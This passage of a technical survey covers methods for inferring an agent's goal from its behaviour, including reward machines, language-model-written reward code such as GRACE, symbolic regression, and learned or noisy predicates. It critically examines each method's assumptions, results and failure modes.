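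Storing every negative example up to length nine took about 25 gigabytes of memory, while storing only the selected ones up to length 13 took 0.15 gigabytes. Total running time fell by about half, from 7,186 to 3,545 seconds.

The procedure stops when the remaining machines differ only in the names of their nodes. In the block task with the stuck node, a search that allowed four nodes would never reach that point, because no question about the agent's choices can distinguish success from failure. Shehab and colleagues suggest stopping once the remaining machines are policy-equivalent, but the method doesn't yet test for this.

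### A Bayesian search

Topper and colleagues extend Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to reward machines so that they can learn from an imperfect agent's demonstrations, whereas a SAT solver treats every negative example as certain. Each observation consists of a state, the label history so far and the agent's action. To score a candidate machine, they build its product with the environment, trace each label history to a node, and apply the Boltzmann-rational rule to the resulting state-node pairs, with $\beta$ set to 50.

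The prior favours machines that rarely give rewards or change node. Each combination of node and label has a prior probability of 3/4 of giving no reward and 3/5 of leaving the machine in the same node. The remaining probability is shared equally among the other rewards and the other nodes. In a machine with three nodes and two possible rewards, one of which is zero, each nonzero reward and each change of node therefore divides the prior by three.

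Even small tasks have millions of possible machines, so Topper and colleagues search them by simulated annealing. The search starts from a random machine and repeatedly proposes a changed version. It always accepts an improvement, and it accepts a worse machine with a probability that falls as a "temperature" parameter goes down. Changing one entry at a time left the search stuck, because several entries often have to change together before the fit improves. The search can therefore change about half of the entries at first, but only one or two towards the end.

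They tested the method on three gridworlds. The first was the recharging task with water and lava from Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2017). In the second, the agent had to bring coffee to an office without touching any decorations. The third had two coffee machines, one for weak coffee worth 1 and one for strong coffee worth 2. After inferring a reward machine, they trained a new agent on it and measured how much of the real reward this agent earned.

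| Task | Nodes | Demonstrations | Candidates sampled per run | Demonstrator's reward | New agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 3 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coffee | 3 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Two coffee machines | 4 | 300 | 10,000 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The new agent beat the demonstrator in both coffee tasks because it didn't copy the demonstrator's mistakes. This is good evidence that the inferred machines reward the right behaviour in these gridworlds, but weaker evidence that they match the real machines. As with Abbeel and Ng's result, an agent can earn a high reward without anyone recovering the reward function, and Topper and colleagues tested the new agent only in the gridworld that the demonstrations came from.

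The method also returns only the machine with the best score, because Topper and colleagues saw no sensible way to average several. If 1,000 machines fit equally well, an observer would see the one favoured by the prior or by chance, with no indication that the others exist.

The score also differs from the posterior because Topper and colleagues raise the likelihood to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the final temperature, and leave the prior unchanged. Without this adjustment, the likelihoods of similar machines would differ so much that the prior would have almost no influence. In the recharging task $T$ was 200. If one machine made the demonstrations $e^{200}$ times as probable as another, its score gained only a factor of $e$, or about 2.7, which would not make up for a single extra change of node.

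Topper and colleagues claim in their abstract that their method compares favourably with the 2017 method of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. They base this claim on an estimate of running time. The older method has to compare every pair of candidates, which was practical with 930 formulas but would take weeks or months with millions of machines. Topper and colleagues knew of no other method for the problem, so they did not compare theirs with DISS, which doesn't need a list of candidates.

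In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Zhou and Li (2022) have a person write a symbolic reward machine that captures the high-level structure of the task but leaves some values unknown. The method then infers these values from expert demonstrations. This suits a designer who knows the stages of a task but not how much each should be worth. For an observer, it has the same weakness as the handwritten list.

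### What the observer must already know

Shehab et al. and Topper et al. both assume that the observer knows how the environment responds to every action and which label belongs to each state. Topper et al. also assume that the number of nodes and the possible reward values are known.

The SAT method requires more information, because the prefix tree policy contains exact probabilities for every square and history. An observer with recorded trajectories has to estimate them. The observer needs about 1,250 visits to the same square after each of two histories to distinguish a probability of 0.30 from one of 0.25 with 80% reliability at the 5% significance level. At that level, about 500 of every 10,000 comparisons between histories that end in the same node would show a difference by chance. Each of these would become a hard constraint, and a single false constraint can exclude the right machine.

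The journal version of the 2025 paper, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, extends the results from fully known policies to demonstrations from an optimal policy. Its examples go beyond small grids to include a robotic arm with continuous movements and data from experiments with mice.

Inferring a reward machine also assumes that the agent's memory tracks its progress through a task. The solver can find the nodes even if the agent is suboptimal or has no goal, as long as the agent's choices depend on its current state and something it remembers. Shehab and colleagues point out that agents need memory both to track progress and to remember facts about the world that they can't currently see. For example, an agent that has passed a key in another corridor may turn back for it, while an agent that hasn't seen the key walks on. If the observer's labels record that sighting,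 the solver puts the two histories in different nodes because they lead to different choices in the same square. The agent's goal may be "collect keys" in both cases, and the extra node would then record only what the agent knows.

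## Inferring reward formulas and reward programs

A reward machine can track which stage of a task the agent has reached, but it represents quantities poorly. "The closer to the chest, the better" needs a separate label for every distance, and "each additional door that closes carries a larger penalty" needs a separate node for every count. A reward program can express either in one line, because ordinary code can measure distances, count events and use earlier events in the episode.

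There are far too many possible programs to enumerate. An observer can shrink the search by having a person write most of the program, or by allowing only mathematical formulas. More recent methods let a language model write whatever code seems plausible and then test it.

### Programs with holes

*Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2021) starts from a sketch, a program that a person has written with the key numbers left blank. In the first example, an agent in an 8-by-8 grid must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal tile. The sketch has five blanks, or holes, for the reward amounts for reaching the goal, unlocking the door, closing it, picking up the key, and dropping the key while the door is still locked.

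Badly chosen reward amounts can teach an agent the wrong behavior. If picking up the key earns 0.3 and dropping it subtracts only 0.1, an agent gains 0.2 each time it does both. After six rounds, it has earned more than it would from reaching a goal worth 1. A very large penalty for closing the door may make an agent that is still learning avoid the door permanently. The person can therefore add constraints, for example that no event earns more than reaching the goal.

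The demonstrations determine the rest. Once its holes are filled, a program $l$ gives each trajectory $\tau$ the probability

$$p(\tau\mid l)=\frac{p(\tau)\,e^{l(\tau)}}{Z_l}.$$

Here $l(\tau)$ is the total reward of the trajectory, $p(\tau)$ is its probability under the environment's own dynamics, and $Z_l$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable. Zhou and Li look for amounts that make these trajectories hard to tell from the expert's. They keep a normal distribution over the amounts and repeat three steps:

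1. Train an agent on the program at the centre of the distribution.
2. Train a neural network to distinguish the agent's trajectories from the expert's.
3. Draw several programs from the distribution, and shift it towards those that favour trajectories the network misclassifies as the expert's.

In the door task, one demonstration worked as well as ten, while two methods that learn a neural reward stayed close to zero. In the hardest task, where most rooms are locked and the keys are hidden in boxes, six demonstrations did about as well as ten, but fewer than six did much worse. Programs learned in small mazes were also used successfully to train agents in larger ones, in one case with nine rooms instead of two.

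Some of this success came from the sketch rather than the inference. Zhou and Li also filled the holes with random amounts that satisfied the constraints. In a 16-by-16 version of the door task, agents trained on these programs learned faster than agents that received a reward only at the goal. In a task with a corridor of rooms, agents learned more slowly with the random amounts than with the goal-only reward, but faster with the inferred amounts. The demonstrations therefore mattered more in the corridor task than in the door task. Neither result shows that the inferred amounts match what the expert cared about, because Zhou and Li measured how well new agents performed.

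### Formulas and the accuracy–length frontier

Symbolic regression searches, without a sketch, for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It typically keeps a population of formulas, alters them at random and retains the best. Long formulas can fit almost anything, so the search balances accuracy against length. *Pareto-Optimal Fronts for Benchmarking Symbolic Regression Algorithms* (Fong and Motani, 2025) calls a formula Pareto-optimal if it has the best accuracy for its length. These formulas form a frontier.

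As an invented example, suppose an observer has a robot's reward in the form of a neural network. The network's output is 0.98 on the recharging tile, then 0.52, 0.33, 0.24 and 0.21 at one, two, three and four steps away. If $d$ is the number of steps, a search might turn up these formulas:

| Formula | Length | $R^2$ | Value at $d=7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.46$ | 1 | 0.000 | 0.46 |
| $0.6^d$ | 3 | 0.963 | 0.03 |
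| $0.82-0.182\,d$ | 5 | 0.825 | −0.45 |
| $1/(1+d)$ | 5 | 0.997 | 0.13 |
| Polynomial of degree four | 17 | 1.000 | 2.03 |

Length is the total count of numbers, variables and operators. $R^2$ is the share of the variation the formula accounts for. Of these five formulas, only the straight line is off the frontier, because $1/(1+d)$ is equally long and more accurate.

The polynomial fits every point exactly, but a robot that followed it would rather stand seven steps from the tile than on it. Under $0.6^d$ and $1/(1+d)$, the robot heads straight for the tile, because both rewards fall with distance. The longer of these two formulas fits the network better, but the robot behaves the same way under both here.

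*Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* tests the approach on navigation and robot tasks. It uses AI Feynman, a program that first fits a neural network to the data and then looks for symmetries and other simplifying properties. A person picks from the three most accurate formulas on the frontier. When the true reward was minus the distance to a goal, the search found it. When the true reward was the exponential of minus the distance, the search returned

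$$0.1\,e^{\cos\Delta x+\cos\Delta y},$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal. Agents learned faster with this formula than with the true reward. But cosines repeat, so the formula reaches its maximum of about 0.74 at the goal and again about 6.3 units to either side. In a large enough maze, an agent could settle at the wrong spot.

The researchers also had four people give approximate rewards to recorded robot movements. For a task where a robot slides a puck to a target, the formula inferred from one data set was the distance between puck and target. A larger and noisier set yielded $-23(uv)^2$, where $v$ is the error in one direction and $u$ is the sum of the errors in the other two. The researchers took this to mean that the labellers cared most about $v$. But the formula is highest whenever $u$ or $v$ is zero, so a puck merely in line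 with the target can score as well as one on it.

These experiments used pairs of states and rewards, but an observer of a trained agent sees only states and actions. A formula fitted directly to trajectories describes behaviour. *NOVA* (2026), for instance, reports a formula for how drivers follow the car ahead, with an S-shaped term that earlier models lacked. Such a formula can predict a driver's response without showing whether the driver wants to save time, save fuel or avoid a crash.

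The alternative is to learn a neural reward from the behaviour first and then fit a formula to that reward. No published study appears to have tested the full process. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, and the formula would describe only the one the network learned. *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) searches for rewards built from arithmetic and logical operators, but it does so to train a new agent, not to explain an existing one.

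### Reward code written by a language model

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, have a language model write the whole reward function in Python. Their method, from Apple, begins with trajectories from an expert and from an agent that acts at random:

1. The language model sees some of the expert trajectories and writes several reward functions. Each should give high values to expert states and low values to all others.
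2. The search picks one of these functions, favouring those with high fitness. The language model receives its code, some states that it scored badly and the values it gave them, and writes a corrected version.
3. The best of the old and new functions survive, and step 2 repeats.
4. A new agent trains on the best function by reinforcement learning. Its states join the negative examples, and the search returns to step 2.

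The listed settings are a population of 20 functions and 100 rounds of evolution. The fitness of a reward function $r$ is

$$f(r)=\mathbb{E}_{s\in S_e}[\log D_r(s)]+\mathbb{E}_{s\in S_n}[\log(1-D_r(s))],\qquad D_r(s)=\frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)}+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

$S_e$ contains the expert states and $S_n$ the negative states. $D_r(s)$ acts as the estimated probability that a state came from the expert, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the comparison policy's probability of the action taken. If $\pi(a\mid s)$ is 0.25, a function that returns 2 for every expert state and −3 for every other state has a fitness of −0.21, compared with zero for perfect separation.

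In one published case, an early version of the code counted the agent as successful if it came within one step of the target object or if the object disappeared from view. A later version counted it as successful only if the target was directly in front of it. The search moved from the first candidate goal to the second by comparing the code's scores with the examples.

### Results on BabyAI and MuJoCo

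BabyAI is a set of small gridworlds with written instructions such as "go to the red ball". Sapora and colleagues used 20 levels, including three they designed themselves in case the language model had seen the public ones. An episode ends when the agent succeeds, so only the last state of each expert trajectory counted as an expert state.

The paper reports that reward accuracy, which it defines as giving every expert state a higher value than every negative state, reached 1.0 on every level with eight expert trajectories. This accuracy must be a separate measure from the fitness formula, because the formula's values are always below zero.

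They then trained new agents on the inferred rewards. For comparison, they trained agents on the true reward and with Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), which trains an agent alongside a neural network that tries to tell its behaviour from the expert's. GAIL received 2,000 expert trajectories per task. These are the success rates for some of the levels:

| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
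|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors in order | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Go to a door | 74% | 99% | 37% |
| Open a door identified by its location | 39% | 100% | 40% |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| Sort two balls into two rooms (new) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| One reward for many tasks | 95% | 92% | 31% |

GRACE used 8 trajectories and GAIL used 2,000, but this gap partly reflects their different inputs as well as the difference between code and neural networks. GAIL's reward network took images as input, while GRACE's code read an array that already listed the object on each square. The GRACE rewards sometimes did better than the true reward because they also gave credit for progress, whereas the true reward came only at the end.

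The three new levels provide little support for the method. Agents rarely or never succeeded at two of them even with the true reward, so those results cannot show whether GRACE found the right goal. On the third, agents did less than half as well with GRACE's reward as with the true one.

MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which the agent controls the joints of a simulated body. Here the researchers repeated step 4 ten times, and each task took about 2,000 language-model calls on average. They ran GRACE with two language models and added a second neural baseline, Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL). The figures are average returns over five runs:

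| Task | True reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3-Coder | GAIL, 10 trajectories | GAIL, 200 | AIRL, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 1,902 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 790 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 3,871 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 4,772 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE did well on Ant, but on Humanoid both neural methods beat it when they had 200 trajectories. The researchers suspect that the language model had trouble interpreting the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid body. On Walker, GRACE's results varied so much between runs, with standard deviations of 576 and 600, that its average is weak evidence of whether it is better than AIRL.

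The reward code for Hopper is readable, but someone who relied on its comments would misread the goal. The code lists bonuses and penalties for numbered features of the body and never explicitly mentions hopping. One comment describes a "strong bonus" when features 0 and 1 are negative, but the line under it subtracts from the reward in that case. Together with a later penalty, a value of −1 for feature 0 lowers the reward by 2.5. The code does give a large reward for feature 5, which is forward speed in the standard Hopper task, and that may be why agents learned to hop.

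### What the fitness measures

The fitness measures how well a reward separates expert states from other states, not how probable the expert's actions would be for a planner with that reward. In the keys-and-chests maze, states from the trained agent would contain more collected keys and more open chests than states from a random one, so both "keys collected" and "chests opened" could separate the two groups. Only a planner would show that an agent that wanted open chests would leave the spare keys alone.

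The fitness can also change without any change in behaviour. Adding 3 to every value in the earlier example gives 5 for expert states and 0 for the rest. In episodes of fixed length, the best policy stays the same, but the fitness drops from −0.21 to −1.61.

Step 4 partly fills the gap, because it trains an agent on the reward and compares the states the agent visits with the expert's. Sapora and colleagues skipped it on BabyAI and on a set of Android phone tasks, where they judged it unnecessary. In the phone data, the expert examples came from the Clock app and the negative examples came from other apps, such as Calculator and Calendar. A reward for just having the Clock app open would separate many of the expert states from the negative ones.

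Another drawback of step 4 is that it labels all of the new agent's states as negative, even when the agent succeeds. If the new agent opens the right door, the search is rewarded for finding some other difference between that state and the expert's.

In the many-task setting, the reward code also receives the agent's instruction, so GRACE has to infer what counts as carrying out "go to the red ball". An observer of a trained network with an unknown goal has no such instruction and would have to discover that the red ball matters at all.

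### The door that matches the key

In the matching-door level, the agent has to find the only key and open the door of the same colour. The inferred reward separated the examples perfectly, but agents trained on it succeeded only 35% of the time.

The reward may have had the wrong objective. A random agent seldom opens any door, so a reward for "some door is open" could score perfectly on these examples. With three doors, an agent that opened the nearest one would be right about a third of the time. GRACE made similar errors on other levels. It often produced rewards that ignored the order of the doors on the two-door level, and on the sorting level it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls regardless of where they landed. Sapora and colleagues note that a suitable negative example would easily fix such errors, but an observer has to suspect the error to know which example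 to add.

The other explanation is poor shaping, where shaping means giving extra reward for progress, such as moving closer to a door. A reward can have the right final objective and still guide a learner badly, perhaps by leading it to the wrong door first. Sparse feedback alone is less convincing, because the true reward was also sparse and agents trained on it reached 79%.

A researcher could tell these explanations apart by comparing the trained agent's inferred reward with its actual success. If the agent earns a high inferred reward by opening the wrong door, it has learned the wrong objective, whereas low inferred reward and little success mean that it failed to learn from the reward it was given.

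Shaping can also produce a wrong objective. In one of the published BabyAI rewards, success earns 100, and every other step earns $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the distance to the target. An agent that waited one square away for a 100-step episode would earn about 50, which is less than it would get for success but would be more if success earned only 10.

On the two-door level, an early reward left agents stuck. Sapora and colleagues then gave the language model complete expert trajectories and asked for a reward that rises steadily along them, and the agents learned much faster. Such a reward helps training but makes the expert's goal harder to infer. If the expert fetches a key on the way to a chest, a reward that rises at every stage will also reward getting the key, so an observer could no longer tell from the code whether the expert wanted keys or only needed them to reach the chest.

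### Programs that replay the data

A reward program could also store every expert state and return 1 for each of them. It would separate the training examples perfectly without identifying any goal. GRACE's fitness formula doesn't rule this out, because it has no penalty for length. Sapora and colleagues guard against it by testing on separate trajectories, and they had several hundred of these per BabyAI level. The test detects memorised states, but not a wrong goal that fits the new examples equally well.

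*Program Synthesis from Partial Traces* (Ferreira, Nicolet and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem in scripts for cloud computing. In the paper's example, an administrator tells a machine to stop, checks its status and forces it to stop if it is still running. The method starts from two logs of this task and writes a program that replays one log or the other. It then rewrites the program step by step to lower a score, which counts 10 for each statement and 1 for each input and each use of the switch between the logs. The score falls from 62 to 41, and the final program works for any machine.

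But two logs are not enough to learn when to force the stop. Ferreira and colleagues point out that with only two, the method would find a simpler condition, which checks whether the machine has the identifier in the first log. It takes at least one more log to favour the condition about the machine's status. A preference for short programs removed most of the replay, but only more data could remove the rest. In a reward program, the equivalent would be a condition such as "the agent is on square (3, 7)" when every demonstration ended there. Demonstrations in different layouts would rule it out.

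### Returning more than one program

GRACE returns only the function with the highest fitness, even if several others score almost as well. An observer who wants a set of candidate goals could start by keeping the final population, though its members may be minor variations of one program because the best functions produce most of the offspring. Running the search several times, or keeping the best program of each kind as Davidson and colleagues did with invented games, would preserve more alternatives.

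The observer would also have to replace the fitness with a prior and a likelihood. For each program, it would use a planner or a newly trained agent to estimate how probable the expert's actions were. This would take a lot of computation. BabyAI agents trained for 10 million steps, so testing a population of 20 programs once would take 200 million steps. For the final weights to reflect the prior, the observer would also have to correct for how likely the language model is to write each program, as open-ended SIPS does for words.

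Zhou and Li's method already maintains a distribution, so an observer could draw many programs from it. The programs would assign different rewards to the key or the door, but all would have the structure of the original sketch.

### Eureka and code as reward

Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, also has a language model write and improve reward code. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) describes it as starting from a description of the task and refining the code according to how well the trained agents perform. Measuring that performance requires the true reward, so Eureka can help an engineer who knows what counts as success and wants a reward that is easier to learn from, but not an observer trying to find out what the true reward is.

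*Code as Reward* (Venuto and colleagues, 2024) does not have the same requirement, but Sapora and colleagues say it depends on an explicit task description or goal states. An observer could adapt either system by still using the language model to propose programs, but scoring each program by how well it explains the agent's actions.

### Scoring programs with a planner

In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025), robots learn from one to three demonstrations. A vision-language model proposes Python programs that might explain what the demonstrator was doing. A planner scores the programs, and the model uses the scores to propose better ones.

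Each program takes the objects in a scene and returns a specification for a planner instead of a reward. The specification is written in a small temporal logic, with goals to achieve, sequences to follow and constraints to maintain. In one example, the task is to put the utensils in a pot upright and in size order. The program picks out the utensils, sorts them by size and returns "the spatula, then the brush". In a kitchen with four different utensils, the same program would return a sequence of four.

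For a program $E$ and a demonstration $\tau$ that starts from the scene $x_0$, the likelihood is

$$P(\tau\mid x_0,E)=\sum_{h} P(h\mid g,s_0)\,P(\tau\mid h,g,s_0).$$

Here $s_0$ is the list of objects reconstructed from the scene, $g$ is the specification that the program returns, and $h$ is a high-level plan such as "pick up the spatula, then place it in the pot". The first factor is the probability of choosing that plan, and the second is the probability of carrying it out with the observed movements. Both allow for mistakes, so a clumsy grasp doesn't rule out the right goal.

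Computing this exactly would mean solving many difficult motion-planning problems for every program, so Zandonati and colleagues use a faster approximation that also favors specific constraints. As with the size principle, each demonstration that follows size order then makes "in size order" more probable relative to "in any order", although both goals allow that demonstration.

In tests on two-dimensional puzzles and a real robot arm, the method raised the success rate in new scenes by 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 with three, compared with systems in which the vision-language model plans without this kind of scoring. Success in a new scene is better evidence that the inferred goal is correct than success in the original one, since a program that only fits the original layout will often fail elsewhere. But a program can still succeed in every test scene for the wrong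 reason, for example by sorting the utensils by weight instead of size when the heavier ones are also larger.

The method searches over programs but leaves the planner unchanged. In the current version, the planner can only pick up, move and place objects, so it cannot properly score a goal that requires pushing or pouring. The program can be more flexible, for example by querying the vision-language model to find out which objects are fluffy, but its specification must still use relations that the robot's perception system can check, such as whether one object is in or on another.

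## Atomic predicates and labelling functions

Temporal logic formulas and reward machines depend on the raw state of the world only through the labels that the labelling function gives it. Reward programs can use more information, but only what is in the state they receive. Adding operators to a language can't recover a distinction that the labels omit.

### What the labels leave out

Let $L(\tau)$ be the sequence of labels along a trajectory $\tau$, where each label is the set of predicates that are true at that step. For any two trajectories,

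$$L(\tau)=L(\tau')\;\Longrightarrow\;g(\tau)=g(\tau')\quad\text{for every goal } g \text{ that reads only labels.}$$

If two trajectories have the same labels at every step, each predicate in a formula has the same value at each step of both. An operator's value at any step depends only on the values of the expressions inside it, so if those agree at every step, the larger expression does too. Applying this from the predicates outwards shows that the whole formula has the same value at step 0 of both trajectories. For a reward machine, both trajectories begin in the starting node, and at each step the same label leads to the same next node and the same reward. A program that reads only labels receives the same input for both trajectories and returns the same score.

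The toy grammar for the keys-and-chests maze has four predicates: *holding*, *nokeys*, *opened* and *nochests*. None of them means "can be picked up". Suppose a maze also contains a gem. One agent collects every key and picks up the gem on the way, while another collects every key by an equally long route that avoids the gem. If both agents pick up keys and open chests at the same steps, their labels are identical, so the two trajectories satisfy any goal in the grammar equally well. The first trajectory better satisfies "collect anything that can be picked up", so the grammar can't express that goal.

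The vocabulary also hides how many keys the agent has. An agent carrying nine keys and an agent carrying one both satisfy *holding*, and *nokeys* is false for both if any key is left on the floor. A reward machine therefore can't pay for each key. This is what happens to the candidate goals from the original experiment:

| Goal | With the four predicates |
|---|---|
| Open every chest | Expressible |
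| Collect every key | Expressible |
| Collect every key, and only then open chests | Expressible |
| Collect anything that can be picked up | Merges with "collect every key" |
| Earn points for each key and each chest | Vanishes, because the labels don't count keys |
| Go to whatever looks like a key on the screen | Loses the inventory display, and what remains merges with "collect every key" |

A predicate for "the agent picked up a key on this step" would restore the points for keys, and one for "nothing is left that can be picked up" would distinguish the two collecting goals.

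Nothing alerts the observer to a merger. At the junction in the earlier example, the posterior was 0.76 for "collect keys" and 0.19 for "collect anything that can be picked up". An observer who couldn't express the second goal would have assigned all 0.95 to the first. If the agent later took a detour to fetch a gem, the detour would still be visible in the planner's raw states, but the observer would have to treat it as the agent's mistake.

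Work on reward machines usually assumes that this problem doesn't arise. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari et al., 2026) requires the labels to keep enough information to determine the reward. An observer who is still looking for the goal can't check this condition the way a designer who knows the reward can.

### Predicates from people and simulators

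Most of the methods so far use predicates that somebody wrote by hand, so they have the same weakness as the handwritten list, at a lower level. A person who never thinks of gems will leave out "can be picked up", which removes every goal that depends on it. The person also has to decide exactly where each predicate stops being true. If "the block is in place" means within 5 centimetres of the target, an agent that is content with 6 will seem to keep failing.

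Simulators offer a ready-made alternative, because their internal state often records what each object is and where it is, as in the array that GRACE's reward code read. *ExoPredicator* (2025), which learns models for robot planning, uses a vision-language model to propose useful concepts and turn them into Python predicates. To keep perception simple, it assumes the state already contains every object feature that any relevant predicate might need.

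A simulator's codes record the distinctions that its programmers needed to run the game. In the keys-and-chests game, they had to distinguish keys from other objects because keys open chests, but they had no such reason to treat the small pictures of keys in the inventory display as objects in the maze. The trained agent saw only pixels and sometimes headed for those pictures. An observer who relied on a list of objects in the maze would have had no predicate for the agent's destination.

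### Clusters of images

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, take predicates from video instead. They assume that subgoals show up more often in expert demonstrations than other states do. In their tests, a simulated robot arm stacks or arranges two or three coloured blocks. The method has four steps:

1. Turn each video frame $s$ into a list of numbers $\phi(s)$, using a neural network that had already learned to classify photographs.
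2. Group frames with similar numbers into clusters, and ignore frames in sparse regions.
3. For each cluster $i$, pick the frame $s_i^*$ closest to its centre as a prototype.
4. Follow the demonstrations from prototype to prototype, and make each move a transition in a reward machine.

The labelling function is then

$$L(s)=\{\,p_i : \lVert\phi(s)-\phi(s_i^*)\rVert<\kappa\,\},$$

so predicate $p_i$ is true when the current frame is close enough to prototype $i$. A person can look at the prototype to see what the predicate means, for example "the red block is on the green one".

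The method found the correct machine in all five tasks, using one to six demonstrations by a programmed expert. New agents trained on these machines learned about as well as agents given a handwritten machine and the true position of every block, except when stacking three blocks, where the handwritten machine led to higher rewards. Sometimes the blocks were in the right place but the frame was too far from the prototype, so the machine stayed in the same node and the agent could be stuck there until the episode ended.

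Baert and colleagues tuned the distance $\kappa$ and two clustering settings separately for each task. One of the clustering settings, the minimum number of frames that made a region dense, ranged from 15 to 110. An observer who didn't know how many subgoals to expect would find these settings harder to choose.

The assumption about frequency fails in two ways. An agent that waits for a slow door produces many similar frames, which may form a cluster even though waiting isn't a subgoal. An agent that always avoids lava produces no frames in which it touches lava, so no cluster can represent touching lava, and the inferred goal can't include the rule against it.

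### Predicates proposed by language models

In *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes predicates and the method tests them against recorded data. In one task, a robot with a fixed set of skills, such as picking up a toy, has to put toys in a box and then wipe the table. For each proposed predicate, the language model guesses whether each skill makes it true (+1), makes it false (−1) or leaves it unchanged (0). For "the hand is empty", picking up a toy should be −1, putting it in the box +1 and wiping the table 0.

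A small neural network then learns, without human labels, to assign the predicate a value in every recorded state so that the values change as predicted. If the guess is wrong, the network often can't find such values. Suppose the language model guesses that picking up a toy makes a predicate true and that nothing makes it false. The predicate would then stay true after the first pick, but it must be false before the second. The network's error stays high, and the language model uses this feedback to revise its guess. A final search keeps the predicates that help a planner reproduce the demonstrated plans.

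Wang and colleagues compared this with Pix2Pred, the method of *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), in which a vision-language model both proposes the predicates and judges whether they are true in each image. Without carefully engineered prompts, Pix2Pred failed to propose "the hand is empty" and gave inconsistent labels in cluttered scenes, so it had no reliable model to plan with. The researchers then helped it in two stages. These are the success rates when planning new tasks from real images:

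| Method | Clearing a table | Retrieving objects from clutter |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 92% | 98% |
| Pix2Pred, given the correct predicates | 33% | 18% |
| Pix2Pred, also given some correct labels | 73% | 87% |

The vision-language model often misjudged whether a predicate was true, so having the right vocabulary was not enough. Both methods used GPT-4o, an old model, so the gap might be smaller with a current one.

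The language model's knowledge of the world mattered less than one might expect. When Wang and colleagues hid the names of the skills and known predicates in three simulated tasks, success on new tasks hardly changed (91.9% against 92.3%), but learning took about three times as long. This is mildly encouraging for an observer of a trained network, since a language model may not propose the right predicate first.

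However, the method solves a different problem from goal inference. It takes the goal predicates as input and invents the intermediate ones a planner needs. It also learns a predicate only if the robot's skills change it consistently. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their predicates are still limited by human prior knowledge, because they come from human demonstrations and from models trained on human data.

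### Noisy labels

Learned predicates are sometimes wrong. Wang and colleagues' classifier for "the hand is empty" reached 88% accuracy on photographs with new objects and backgrounds, and only after they had enlarged its training set with altered copies of its images. At that accuracy, about one label in eight is wrong, and a single wrong label can cause an exact formula learner to infer the wrong formula.

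Even a very accurate sensor can be unreliable when it reports a rare event. Parac and colleagues give the example of a 12-by-9 grid with coffee machines on two of its 108 squares. The sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is a machine. If an agent visits every square once, the sensor will on average detect 1.98 real machines and give 1.06 false alarms on the other 106 squares. The probability that a report of coffee is correct is therefore only $1.98/3.04$, or about 65%.

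A simple response is to treat a predicate as true whenever its probability exceeds a threshold. In one of Parac and colleagues' tests, every detection had a probability of 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 worked well, but one of 0.9 rejected every detection and left nothing to learn from.

Their own method, Prob-IRM, keeps the probabilities. From each episode, it draws ten label sequences that might be the true one and gives each a penalty. It then looks for the reward machine that minimises

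$$\text{length of the machine}+\text{total penalty of the sequences it gets wrong}.$$

The learner can leave an odd sequence unexplained if fitting it would require a more complicated machine. The agent assigns a probability to each node, so after the coffee sensor fires, it is 65% sure it has reached the "has coffee" node.

This belief can rise without new evidence. If the agent stands still and gets the same reading twice more, its confidence goes from 65% to 88% and then 96%, because the method counts each reading as independent. Parac and colleagues saw little harm from this in their experiments. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) addresses the problem by training a network to take earlier readings into account, but that training requires perfect labels.

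In gridworld tasks such as fetching coffee, Prob-IRM did about as well as an agent with the correct handwritten machine, except when the noise was high and the task hard. An older method that assumes perfect labels solved the same tasks without noise but did much worse when noise was added. Prob-IRM also struggled with longer tasks. When detections were 80% reliable, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, began to struggle at four and mostly failed at five. Each extra place makes an episode without labelling errors less likely, so the learner gets fewer clean examples of success.

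When Parac and colleagues made all the sensors in the coffee task noisy, the learned machine was better for training the agent than the correct one. With the correct machine, false readings could build up until the agent believed it had finished, which ended the episode too soon. The learned machine was slower to move towards success. But an observer who took the learned machine as a description of the goal would mistake this precaution against sensor errors for something the agent wanted.

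Prob-IRM also receives a noise-free signal of whether each episode ended in success or failure. An observer of a trained agent has no such signal, so inferring the agent's goal from noisy labels is harder.

More accurate labels don't always help, because the agent acts on its own perception. A perfect key detector would detect no key at the inventory display, so the maze agent's trips there would look like mistakes. With a less accurate detector that mistook the pictures of keys for real ones, the trips would be easy to explain. The observer would then have to decide whether the agent wanted keys and mistook the pictures for them or wanted things that look like keys, and both descriptions predict the same trips.

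### Learning the labels from behaviour

The agent's choices can show which distinctions matter to it. Shehab and colleagues (2026) infer the labels and the reward machine together, without seeing labels, rewards or nodes. They compare histories of raw states instead of histories of labels, but they still use the rule that histories leading to different choices must end in different nodes.

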